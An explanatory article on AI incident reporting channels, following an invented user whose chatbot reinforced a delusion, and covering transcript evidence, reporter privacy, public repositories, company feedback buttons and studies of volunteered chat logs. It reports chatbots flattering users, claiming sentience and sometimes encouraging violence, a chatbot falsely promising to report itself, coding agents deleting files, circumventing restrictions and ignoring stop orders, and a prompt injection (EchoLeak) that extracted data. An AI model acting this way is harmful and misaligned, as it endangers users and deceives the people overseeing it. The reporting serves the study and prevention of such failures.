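# How AI failure reporting channels can collect private conversations that users will trust them with

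## What a transcript adds to a failure report, and what the reporter risks

AI incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems so that developers, regulators and researchers can find the causes and prevent a repeat. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had such systems. For AI, the main channels are public databases that draw on news stories and public submissions, such as the AI Incident Database (AIID), and AI companies' own feedback forms. Reports from people matter because automated monitoring misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that some harms come to light only if the affected person reports them.

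When a chatbot fails someone, the conversation is often the fullest evidence of what happened. Ruth, an invented user, keeps the accounts at a freight company in a small town. She asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and mentions a pattern in the invoice numbers. Over five weeks, the chatbot encourages her to believe that the numbers are a coded warning meant for her. She uploads her employer's invoices, describes an argument with her sister, whom she names, and gives the name and dose of a medication she has stopped taking. By the time she realizes the belief was false, she has slept badly for a month and sent her manager two alarming emails. She wants to report what happened, and she still has the whole log.

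### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, or nearly did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides incidents into harm events and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Ruth's case would have been a near miss if her sister had talked her out of the idea on the second day. A hazard exists before any incident occurs, and is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm, such as a model's tendency to agree with whatever a user proposes.

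A report is one person's or organisation's account of an incident, so Ruth and her sister could each file a report about the same five weeks. A transcript is the stored text of a conversation between a user and an AI system, including any uploaded files and tool actions the system saved.

Official definitions vary. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger, which would include a near miss. The AIID accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event". The EU AI Act requires companies to report only a "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health. California's SB 53, whose definition New York has adopted, covers a short list of "critical safety incidents" at the most advanced developers, most of them involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. By the wording that Sidhu and colleagues compare, Ruth's case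 belongs in the AIID, might meet the EU test if she became seriously ill, and falls outside California's list. Probably nobody has a legal duty to report it, and it enters the record only if she or someone close to her sends it in.

### What the log can establish

Ruth might write in her summary, "The chatbot convinced me that our invoices contained a secret message." That is honest, but it doesn't say who first proposed the idea. The log does, because it keeps the messages in order and separates the speakers. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam Raine, whose death led to a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI, had mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, which had mentioned it 1,275 times. Nobody could reconstruct those figures from memory. The counts alone don't show that ChatGPT's replies were harmful, since a reply that offers a crisis line also mentions suicide, but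 a reader with the log can check which replies offered one.

A transcript also preserves exact wording, which can matter. The New York Times covered the case of Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT had fed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then read the full chats, which run to more than a million words. Fortune (2025) reported that his analysis revealed previously unknown facts, including that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks things that were false. According to Futurism, when Brooks demanded that the chatbot report itself to OpenAI, it promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review". A summary would include such a promise only if the user remembered it and thought it important. Researchers have begun to study volunteered logs in groups, as in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals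 through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

The date and model version can point to a cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it more inclined to flatter and agree. The company called it "noticeably more sycophantic", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, and may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. If Ruth's five weeks included an update like that, an investigator could compare the replies from before and after it.

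Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them a useful report needs the model, its version, the way the user reached it (website, app or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Ruth may not know the version, and text copied from a chat window may not show it, but accurate timestamps would let the company look it up.

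Gradual change is hard to convey second-hand. A screenshot of an absurd reply from week five of a conversation omits the small agreements that led up to it, which the full log would show. The length of a conversation may also contribute to failures. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI committed to strengthening its safeguards for longer conversations.

A user's transcript normally lacks the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the output of safety filters and, in many products, the model's full reasoning. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Without this information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. Ruth's log also cannot prove what happened away from the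 screen, including whether she really stopped her medication.

Companies hold much of the missing material, but not indefinitely. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if it had detected a violation of its rules. Once a company deletes its copy, the user's may be the only one left.

### What Ruth risks by sending it

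Even with her name removed, publication would identify her to anyone who can connect a freight company, a small town and a run of dates. Her manager is well placed to do so, and the log shows that she uploaded company invoices to an outside service. Wei and Heim identify fear of being recognised and facing reprisals as a primary reason individuals do not report. Of the 12 current systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, nine allow public disclosure and only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

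The AI company presents a different difficulty because it already has the conversation on its servers, and a report links the complaint to an account. Deleting Ruth's name does not break that link, because the company can search for her exact words for as long as it keeps its logs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a complaint by an anonymous plaintiff about another person's use of the product. OpenAI responded that it had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". The plaintiff may well have welcomed this, but a company could trace a reporter who does not want to be identified in the same way.

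Courts and police may be able to obtain a report from whoever holds it, and that possibility alone deters people from reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded reports from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Physicians worry about their own liability, while Ruth has more reason to worry that five weeks of her private thoughts could become evidence in a dispute with her employer. In the few cases where a transcript contains sexual images of children, possessing or submitting it may itself be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this.

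Ruth can accept these risks for herself, but not for her sister or the customers named on the invoices, who never agreed to talk to a chatbot and won't see the consent form. The harm to such people can be serious. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that a stalker used ChatGPT to produce long, authoritative-looking documents and sent them to the plaintiff's family, friends, colleagues and clients. A database that published that user's transcript would spread the same material again.

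### Seven design choices

Which of these risks Ruth runs depends on how the recipient has set up its channel. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and rail, and identified seven design choices that any reporting system involves.

| Dimension | Options | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Whether the channel exists to improve the chatbot or to hold its maker responsible |
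| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments | Ruth could write to the company, a government agency or an independent database |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, because the harm was to her health |
| How far the risk materialised | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm event | Harm event |
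| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for her |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Who learns that she sent the report |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Who reads the transcript next |

Proposals for AI reporting often leave out the choices that would matter most to the person reporting. Wei and Heim coded 30 academic and policy articles against the framework, and only three addressed all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and 14 did not discuss what would happen after a report came in.

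Mandatory reporting has advanced further, but the mandates apply to companies. The conference version of Wei and Heim (2026) lists China, the EU, California and South Korea as the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. Two of them also provide for reports from ordinary people: China requires providers to create channels for users to report problems, and California's law provides for a public hotline.

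Open, confidential and anonymous reporting differ in who knows the reporter's identity. In open reporting, everyone who receives the information knows it. In confidential reporting, the recipient knows it and agrees not to disclose it. In anonymous reporting, only the reporter knows it. Wei and Heim classify de-identified reports as anonymous, but if the name is removed only after a report arrives, the report is confidential when it arrives, and the reporter has to trust whoever opens it.

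If Ruth reports anonymously, investigators cannot go back to her to ask which app she used or whether a gap in the log means that she deleted something. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable for this reason. They also cite evidence that reporters still worry about being identified in anonymous systems. That worry is well founded when the report includes a transcript. A form that never asks for Ruth's name gives her little protection if she attaches a conversation in which she mentions her employer, her sister and her prescription.

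### Why learning and accountability pull apart

Wei and Heim argue that learning and accountability often require opposite designs, and that systems that pursue both are rare. Learning depends on people close to a failure describing it frankly, including their own part in it, while accountability requires someone with the power to punish to act on what they describe. Companies will stay silent if a regulator invites them to report their own failures voluntarily but can fine them for what they disclose. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems with one goal each, such as a voluntary scheme for learning, modeled on aviation's, and a citizen channel for accountability, whose reports can lead to regulatory audits.

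The argument only partly fits Ruth. She did not build the chatbot, so a possible fine for its maker would not deter her, and she might even hope for one. For her, the goals conflict because they require different things of the transcript. Researchers who want to know why a model reinforces delusions can probably work from a copy without her sister's name or her employer's. Anyone who wants to prove a case against the company has to show that the log is genuine and whose it is, and the company will want to read and contest all of it.

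Brooks's log has figured in both kinds of work. Adler studied it for safety lessons, and Brooks has sued OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* sets out his claim that he used earlier versions for months without incident, until the release of GPT-4o changed the product's behaviour. Brooks sued under his own name. Someone who wants to help researchers without taking part in a lawsuit needs a channel that can keep research separate from litigation.

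The best-known example of separation is in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, handed its Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which has no power to regulate them. NASA de-identifies the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But an independent recipient is not enough by itself. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, and only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete with each other and have almost none of the labour unions that help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. Their doubt is about companies and their staff, but Ruth can send a report without an employer signing up first.

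A well-protected independent channel may go unused while people press the feedback button in front of them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem went to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% went to a government agency. Adding channels also adds confusion. In the US, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting because each has limitations alone, with a common set of minimum requirements to keep the data comparable. An AI reporting system could spare users the choice of channel by following the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports at a single point of contact and forwards them to the right agency. A transcript is more sensitive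 than a notice of an oil spill, so Ruth would need to approve each destination.

Careful rules can make a duty to report compatible with protection for the reporter. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, points to EU Regulation 376/2014 on aviation, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with compulsory de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the reporter. However, this example does not show that one report can safely be used for both learning and punishment.

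The same paper proposes different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing a failure and for court. Standardised reports would avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that many reports share each one. Ruth's public entry might then record only that a chatbot reinforced an adult's false belief over several weeks, with harm to health. That would protect her sister but leave out the order of the messages, the exact replies and the conversation's gradual drift, so anyone investigating the cause would still need the transcript.

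## What existing AI incident repositories and company feedback buttons collect

If Ruth looked for somewhere to send her log, she would find half a dozen public repositories of AI failures and a feedback button beneath the chatbot's replies. The repositories rely almost entirely on already published material, so she would have to make her log public before they could include it. The button can send a whole conversation with one click, but it goes to the company whose product failed her, and outside researchers normally never see it.

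### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), and anyone may submit to it. In mid-November 2026, the highest entry number on its home page was 1828. The number of incidents in the database is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when they merge two entries.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries between May and July 2026. Eleven concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks, the group Ruth's case would belong to. Atherton warns against reading such numbers as rates of harm. For example, the batch has a large cluster from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then went back through older local coverage.

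*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; second version, 1 October 2026) sets out the rules for the database's editors. The database records only publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not judge whether they are true. A "report" is a source document, such as a news article, a regulator's notice or a court filing. A private message from Ruth about her five weeks would not count as one.

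Editors give each event its own entry, which they call an incident ID, and attach every report about the event to it. If a local newspaper covered Ruth's case, her sister blogged about it and Ruth later sued, editors would attach all three documents to one incident ID because they treat a lawsuit as a later stage of the same event.

Another person's similar experience is a separate event, but it may be a "variant" only if both events involve the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. Incident 1569 concerns a California man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. Ruth's case might be a variant of it if she also used GPT-4o. If she doesn't know which model she used, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to link the two entries only as related. A general claim that chatbots reinforce delusions, with no identifiable event, is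 an "issue" and is not included in the incident collection.

Editors also consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A false or offensive chatbot reply qualifies only if there is something more, such as reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. Ruth's case has all of these. Her log would also help editors judge whether the AI system caused the harm, whereas an editor with only a newspaper article has to depend on what the journalist found out.

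### What would happen to Ruth's log

The first field on the AIID's submission form is for the source's web address, and Ruth has none. She could paste the log into the text field, but an editor would have no public document to check it against, and the rule about publicly documented allegations would probably keep it out.

She could fix that by posting the log on social media. Atherton and McGregor rank sources for a new entry in four tiers:

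1. primary public documents, such as court filings and official investigations
2. independent reports with clear sourcing
3. specialised or local sources with facts unavailable elsewhere
4. first-hand social media posts, when they are the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate them

They tell editors to avoid screenshots and reposts whose origin nobody can trace. A public link to the conversation on the chatbot's own website would therefore serve Ruth better than screenshots, but it would also expose the whole conversation to anyone who opened the link.

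If Ruth then posted the log, AIID editors would have to preserve its complete substantive text and could not paraphrase, summarise or "improve" it. That rule is sensible for news articles, which may disappear or change, but here it would copy her sister's name, her prescription and the customers on the invoices into a second archive, and the AIID offers its complete database for download. Deleting her post the next day would not remove that copy. Depending on where she lives, Ruth might have a legal right to have the AIID delete it, but nobody could recall the copies that other people had already downloaded.

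The editors' entry would reveal much less. Editors aim for a cautious title in the past tense and one paragraph of about 500 characters. For Ruth, the title might be "Chatbot Reportedly Reinforced User's False Belief in Coded Messages in Company Invoices", with "chatbot users" as the harmed party. Atherton and McGregor prefer to describe harmed people as a group rather than name them, and would replace an elderly fraud victim's name with "elderly scam victims" if the person's identity added nothing. They allow names when the person is central to the event or has chosen to speak publicly, for instance as a plaintiff.

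In practice, quite a few incident titles name people. The list that Atherton published in August 2026, before the current version of the guide, names the man in Incident 1569 and a woman who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. He notes that editors may revise older titles. But even a title without a name gives limited protection, because the attached articles may still name people.

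The AI Incident Database's *Privacy Policy* lets people who submit reports appear as "Anonymous", and the site lists the others by name on a public leaderboard. Choosing "Anonymous" hides a person's name from other users, but the report is not strictly anonymous because the site automatically logs each visitor's internet address, browser and time of visit. The AIID reserves the right to disclose personal information to comply with the law or to protect itself against legal liability, and it does not promise to keep the content of submissions confidential.

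The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a page for viewing submissions under review. Ruth might also not expect that, if other visitors can open this page, they could read any transcript in her submission before an editor decides whether to reject it.

### Repositories that draw on the same public record

AIAAIC collects incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its terms for reporters are nearly the opposite of the AIID's. In a November 2025 version of its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC requires an email address and the reporter's "real" first and last name, and promises to handle all reports "in strict confidence". This is confidential reporting as defined above. AIAAIC does not explain on the form who will see the name, how long it will keep it or what would happen if a court asked for it. The form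 runs on Google Forms, so Google's systems also handle the answers.

AIAAIC promises to keep Ruth's name private, but the promise is of little use to her because she can't send her log. The form has no field for uploading a file, and it requires links to "high quality, trusted" news, research or other coverage of the incident, so she can't submit a report until someone else has written about what happened.

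The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger than the AIID because software assembles it from news articles. In mid-September 2026, it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. That total is not comparable with the AIID's because it includes hazards. One entry from September 2026 is based on an article about possible future misuse of AI for espionage and cyberattacks, and the monitor's AI-generated explanation classes it as a hazard.

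The OECD monitor contains only incidents covered in the news. An entry from November 2026 names a University of Chicago law professor whose lecture notes and syllabus Claude accidentally deleted. Other people have presumably lost files in the same way but do not appear because nobody wrote an article about them.

A large collection of incidents can still lack detail about individual cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The paper excluded duplicates, so these figures don't measure how many such cases each repository held. In 112 of the incidents, the public reporting had too little detail to identify the kind of harm the individual child had suffered.

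MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. It doesn't collect incidents itself and sends anyone with a new one to the AIID. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts read the AIID's source documents on ten incidents and rated how severe the harm was. Their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The update lists incomplete incident reports among the likely reasons. Ten incidents is a small sample, and differences in the reviewers' experience probably played a part too. Several of the language models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement, but a classifier can't recover details that the journalists never had.

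The newest of these collections, the Agent Incident Registry, covers failures of AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools or with authority delegated by a user. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe 487 records as of early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs at least one source that the curators have retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes what happened. The curators set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve any supporting source.

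The Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident* (2026) asks for a source and a description of up to 2,000 characters, enough for perhaps a page of Ruth's log. The registry would not publish her contact details, and she could ask to appear as "Anonymous". Her case would probably fall outside the registry's scope even if a newspaper had covered it, because her chatbot talked to her and did not act on her behalf.

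Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the choice of sources affects such a collection. Their main group was 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI had acted, and 24% of these involved actual harm to someone. Excluding the one website that supplied 75 of the records raised that share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Much of the collection consists of security researchers demonstrating weaknesses before anyone was hurt, because these researchers publish their findings, while people with experiences like Ruth's mostly don't publish theirs.

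AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, focuses on weaknesses in AI systems more than on events in people's lives. A contributor documents a flaw, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user proposes, ideally with a test that others can repeat. Someone could prepare such an entry from Ruth's log without quoting her, by writing new prompts that provoke the same behaviour. The entry would not record that the flaw had harmed anyone.

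The table compares the five repositories that catalogue incidents.

| Repository | Who may submit | Evidence accepted | Can a private transcript enter? | What it publishes | How it names people | What it promises the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone | Public documents, with first-hand posts ranked last | Only once it is public | A short entry and the attached sources | Harmed class first, individuals where useful | The option to appear as "Anonymous" |
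| AIAAIC | Anyone who gives an email address and real name | Links to published coverage | No | Entries that pass its review | The form asks for affected organisations | "Strict confidence", without details |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers the news | News articles | No | Event summaries with AI-generated reasons | Some entries name individuals | Nothing specific, since its sources are news articles |
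| MIT tracker | It refers people to the AIID | AIID reports | No | Classifications and charts | It relies on AIID records | Nothing of its own |
| Agent Incident Registry | Anyone | A retrievable source with a confirming quotation | No | A coded record with its source | It credits submitters unless they choose "Anonymous" | Contact details stay unpublished |

These repositories have a good reason to insist on public sources. They have small staffs and cannot demand a company's logs. With a public document, any reader can check the entry, and somebody else has already decided to disclose the story. An archive that took private transcripts would have to judge whether each one was genuine, decide what to remove from it, and keep the original secure. None of the five is set up to do this. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn that the AIID may under-represent harms inside private organisations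 and harms to marginalised groups.

### Transcripts that users post themselves

Some people publish their conversations, usually as screenshots, and researchers can collect those without waiting for a journalist to report them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X (formerly Twitter). They looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent ignoring a direct order to stop.

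The researchers first collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text in the remaining images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Finally, the researchers kept posts scoring 5 or more and merged those about the same event.

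Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 this produced:

- 3,391,950 posts collected
- 183,420 left after the first screening
- 895 with a score of 5 or more
- 698 separate incidents

That is about one incident for every 4,900 posts. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score of 5, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Agreement between the model and their consensus (0.77) was slightly higher than agreement between the two experts (0.70). The researchers had picked those 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they were studying, so the test is weak evidence of how many real incidents the model missed among the other 183,000.

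The collection includes events that news-based repositories miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. Many of the incidents in the collection involved coding agents that deleted files or got around a restriction, which matters to developers but rarely makes the news.

A shared link to a conversation on the company's own site usually shows a longer exchange than a screenshot does, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard it as impossible to fake. A screenshot can capture an agent working outside a chat window, but anyone can doctor one, and it shows only what the user chose to include. The researchers filtered out jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but accept that some fakes may remain. When more certainty is needed, they suggest contacting the person who posted, which is possible only because that person is identifiable.

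Their approach to privacy relies on users having chosen to post. They removed usernames, display names and user IDs before anyone reviewed the posts, and used only language models whose providers do not keep inputs for training. Removing account details would not catch a name inside a screenshot. The paper also undoes some of the protection by listing the post number and a permanent link for most of its examples, which lets readers see who wrote the posts. This exposure may be acceptable for a developer who wanted colleagues to see a misbehaving agent, but Ruth's sister would have had no say in the posting.

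The method also depends on who is willing to post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that X users are disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, that developers inside companies may be bound by confidentiality, and that less technical users may not recognise when something unusual has happened. For most of her five weeks, Ruth does not notice anything wrong, so she has no reason to report the chatbot that supports her false belief. Afterwards, she would have to describe her breakdown publicly from an account that her manager might find. Even if she posted, the classifier might give her post a low score, because a chatbot that sincerely agrees with a user is not obviously hiding anything.

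For the same reason, the trend in the data is hard to interpret. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Better evidence of misbehaviour was becoming more common on X, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not tell how much of that came from the models themselves, wider use of agents or people posting about agents more often.

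### Feedback buttons

The feedback button avoids several of these problems. Ruth would not need a news article, a public account or a copy of the log, because the company already has the conversation and can attach it to her complaint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google applied the terms described below to their consumer chatbots in late 2025, and all three revise them often.

When a user rated a ChatGPT reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could use the entire conversation for training, even if the user had opted out of training. Authorised employees and outside contractors bound by confidentiality could read users' content for certain purposes, including investigating abuse and handling support requests. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, unless it had already separated the text from the account or had a legal or security reason to keep it.

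Anthropic also stored the whole conversation when a user rated one of Claude's replies, and kept it for up to five years. It could use the feedback for research and model training after separating it from the user's ID. Google had human reviewers, some working for outside contractors, read some Gemini chats and feedback after disconnecting them from users' accounts. It kept the reviewed material for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original chat. Google advised people not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see.

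Removing the account ID does little to disguise a conversation like Ruth's, since the names and details inside it remain. A click that feels like a small complaint about one reply can also let the company keep a chat for years that she might otherwise have deleted. But if Ruth wants the company to investigate, long storage helps her, because the evidence will still exist when someone eventually looks.

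The button may also send less than Ruth intends. It sends only the conversation that contains the reply, so if she had opened a new chat every few days, one click would deliver only the last chat. The company could find the earlier ones through her account, but once it has separated the feedback from that account, the reviewer may be unable to find them and so miss the slow drift over five weeks.

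None of these terms gave Ruth a way to pass her report on to an independent body. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains why companies are reluctant to create one. He started work on the AIID in 2018 hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. A company that writes down how its product harmed someone creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain. Many companies therefore collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

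He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make chatbots safer, and it is probably more realistic than expecting companies to publish the complaints they receive. It would also keep the evidence inside the company. Ruth's click might lead to a fix, but she would have no way to know, and a researcher studying the same failure at another company would never learn that her case existed.

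## What researchers learned from volunteered chat logs and accounts of harm

Two research teams have obtained the kind of private material that public repositories don't accept, and both got much of it through a support group. Moore and colleagues collected whole chat logs, while *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed short written accounts. Both studies are case series, which describe people with a similar experience and have no comparison group. Participants believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them.

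### The Human Line Project

In March 2025 a relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, became convinced that he had created a sentient AI with ChatGPT, and spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital against his will. Brisson looked for help for families like his and found little, so he wrote a questionnaire and sent it to people who had described similar experiences on Reddit. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he messaged about 25 people in the first week and got around 10 replies, six of which involved a death or a hospitalisation. That is a good response to messages from a stranger, but these people had already chosen to post about their experiences.

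The questionnaire grew into the Human Line Project, which had documented more than 240 cases by November 2025. The project also runs a support group of about 200 members on Discord, a chat platform. Some members are recovering from delusions, and others are friends and relatives of people who had them.

Members had reasons to confide in each other first. Allan Brooks told NPR about his shame and embarrassment. Another member, James, had spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. When he sent his friends an article about Brooks and told them the same thing had happened to him, they replied with a few words of sympathy. He let NPR use only his middle name because he feared repercussions at work. A woman whose mother had grown close to a chatbot said the group spared her from raising the subject again with her husband. Ruth might turn to the group for similar reasons, and someone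 who recognised her story would reply, which no incident database offers.

James was still trying to rescue the chatbot when he came across the article about Brooks. Until then, he didn't think he had any harm to report. Press coverage therefore helps some people recognise that they have had a similar experience, as well as advertising the reporting channel.

In *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, Harrison Dupré describes early incidents in which people still in crisis joined the group and posted long, often AI-generated messages about their delusions. Moderators now meet applicants on a video call before admitting them, so they have usually seen the faces of members who use pseudonyms. They also run a separate channel for friends and family.

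### Nineteen chat logs

Moore and colleagues collected logs from September 2025 to January 2026. Some people answered the team's online survey after seeing a public announcement, hearing about it from someone else or talking to a journalist. The survey had optional questions about a few personal details and the person's experience, and an optional upload for the chat logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which had identifiers removed, with each person's consent, before the researchers saw the text. The project passed on no demographic details. The team knew the age or gender of only four participants.

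Nineteen logs were usable. The researchers excluded eight logs in languages other than English, files that were hard for software to read, such as images, and logs without evidence of delusions. They would probably have excluded Ruth's case if she had kept only screenshots.

The file format also affected what the researchers could learn. Ten participants sent JSON files, the format of ChatGPT's own export, which can record the exact model and the time of each message. Eight sent PDF or Word documents, which gave the team neither the model nor the times. The researchers also had to decide what to keep from the official exports. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT stores the alternatives as branches of a tree, and the researchers kept one branch. They left out hidden entries, which users never see but which can influence a reply.

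The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Two participants account for nearly half of the messages, so a percentage of all messages mainly describes those two people. The paper avoids this problem for its broad categories of behaviour by averaging across participants.

Before the analysis, the team used Presidio, a Microsoft program, to find names, email addresses and phone numbers in the logs, and replaced those it found with invented ones. They then wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. The 391,562 messages were too many to code by hand, so the team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each message matched each code from 0 to 10, based on the message and the three before it. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for codes about self-harm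 and violence.

This step sent intimate conversations to Google, another AI company. Moore and colleagues name the model and its settings, but they do not state in their methods section or ethics statement whether participants agreed to this or whether Google could keep the text. The software had already replaced the names it recognised, but in a case like Ruth's, Google would still have received her account of the medication she stopped taking and the argument with her sister.

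To test the model, members of the team judged 560 messages, made up of ten that the model had flagged for each code and ten chosen at random for each code. Three people judged each message. The model matched the majority 77.9% of the time, and its agreement with them after correcting for chance (0.57) was close to their agreement with each other (0.61). Most of its mistakes were false flags. People confirmed just 183 of the 299 messages it flagged, and it missed only eight that they counted as matches. The model was much less accurate on some codes than on others.

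| What the message does | Model's figure | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot summarises the user's words back to them | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |

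The figure for sentience is fairly reliable. The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, and the human judges rarely agreed on what counted. The last two codes contribute to the paper's best-known result, that chatbots were sycophantic (flattering or over-agreeable) in more than 70% of their messages, so that figure also calls for caution.

All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or a strong friendship with it, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot.

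Two researchers checked every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. It discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the violent messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% in the main results and 17% in one passage, and people confirmed only three of ten messages that the model had flagged for this. The frequency is therefore uncertain, but the chatbot did sometimes encourage violence. When one user talked of killing staff at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

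### 185 written accounts

Morrin and colleagues, based at King's College London, studied far more people, with less text about each. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Human Line Project received 137 responses to its web form from people writing about themselves and 100 from people writing about someone else. It removed identifiers and sent the responses to the researchers, who discarded duplicates and responses that were empty or contained too little information to use. That left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Most of the second-hand ones came from partners, parents, siblings or children.

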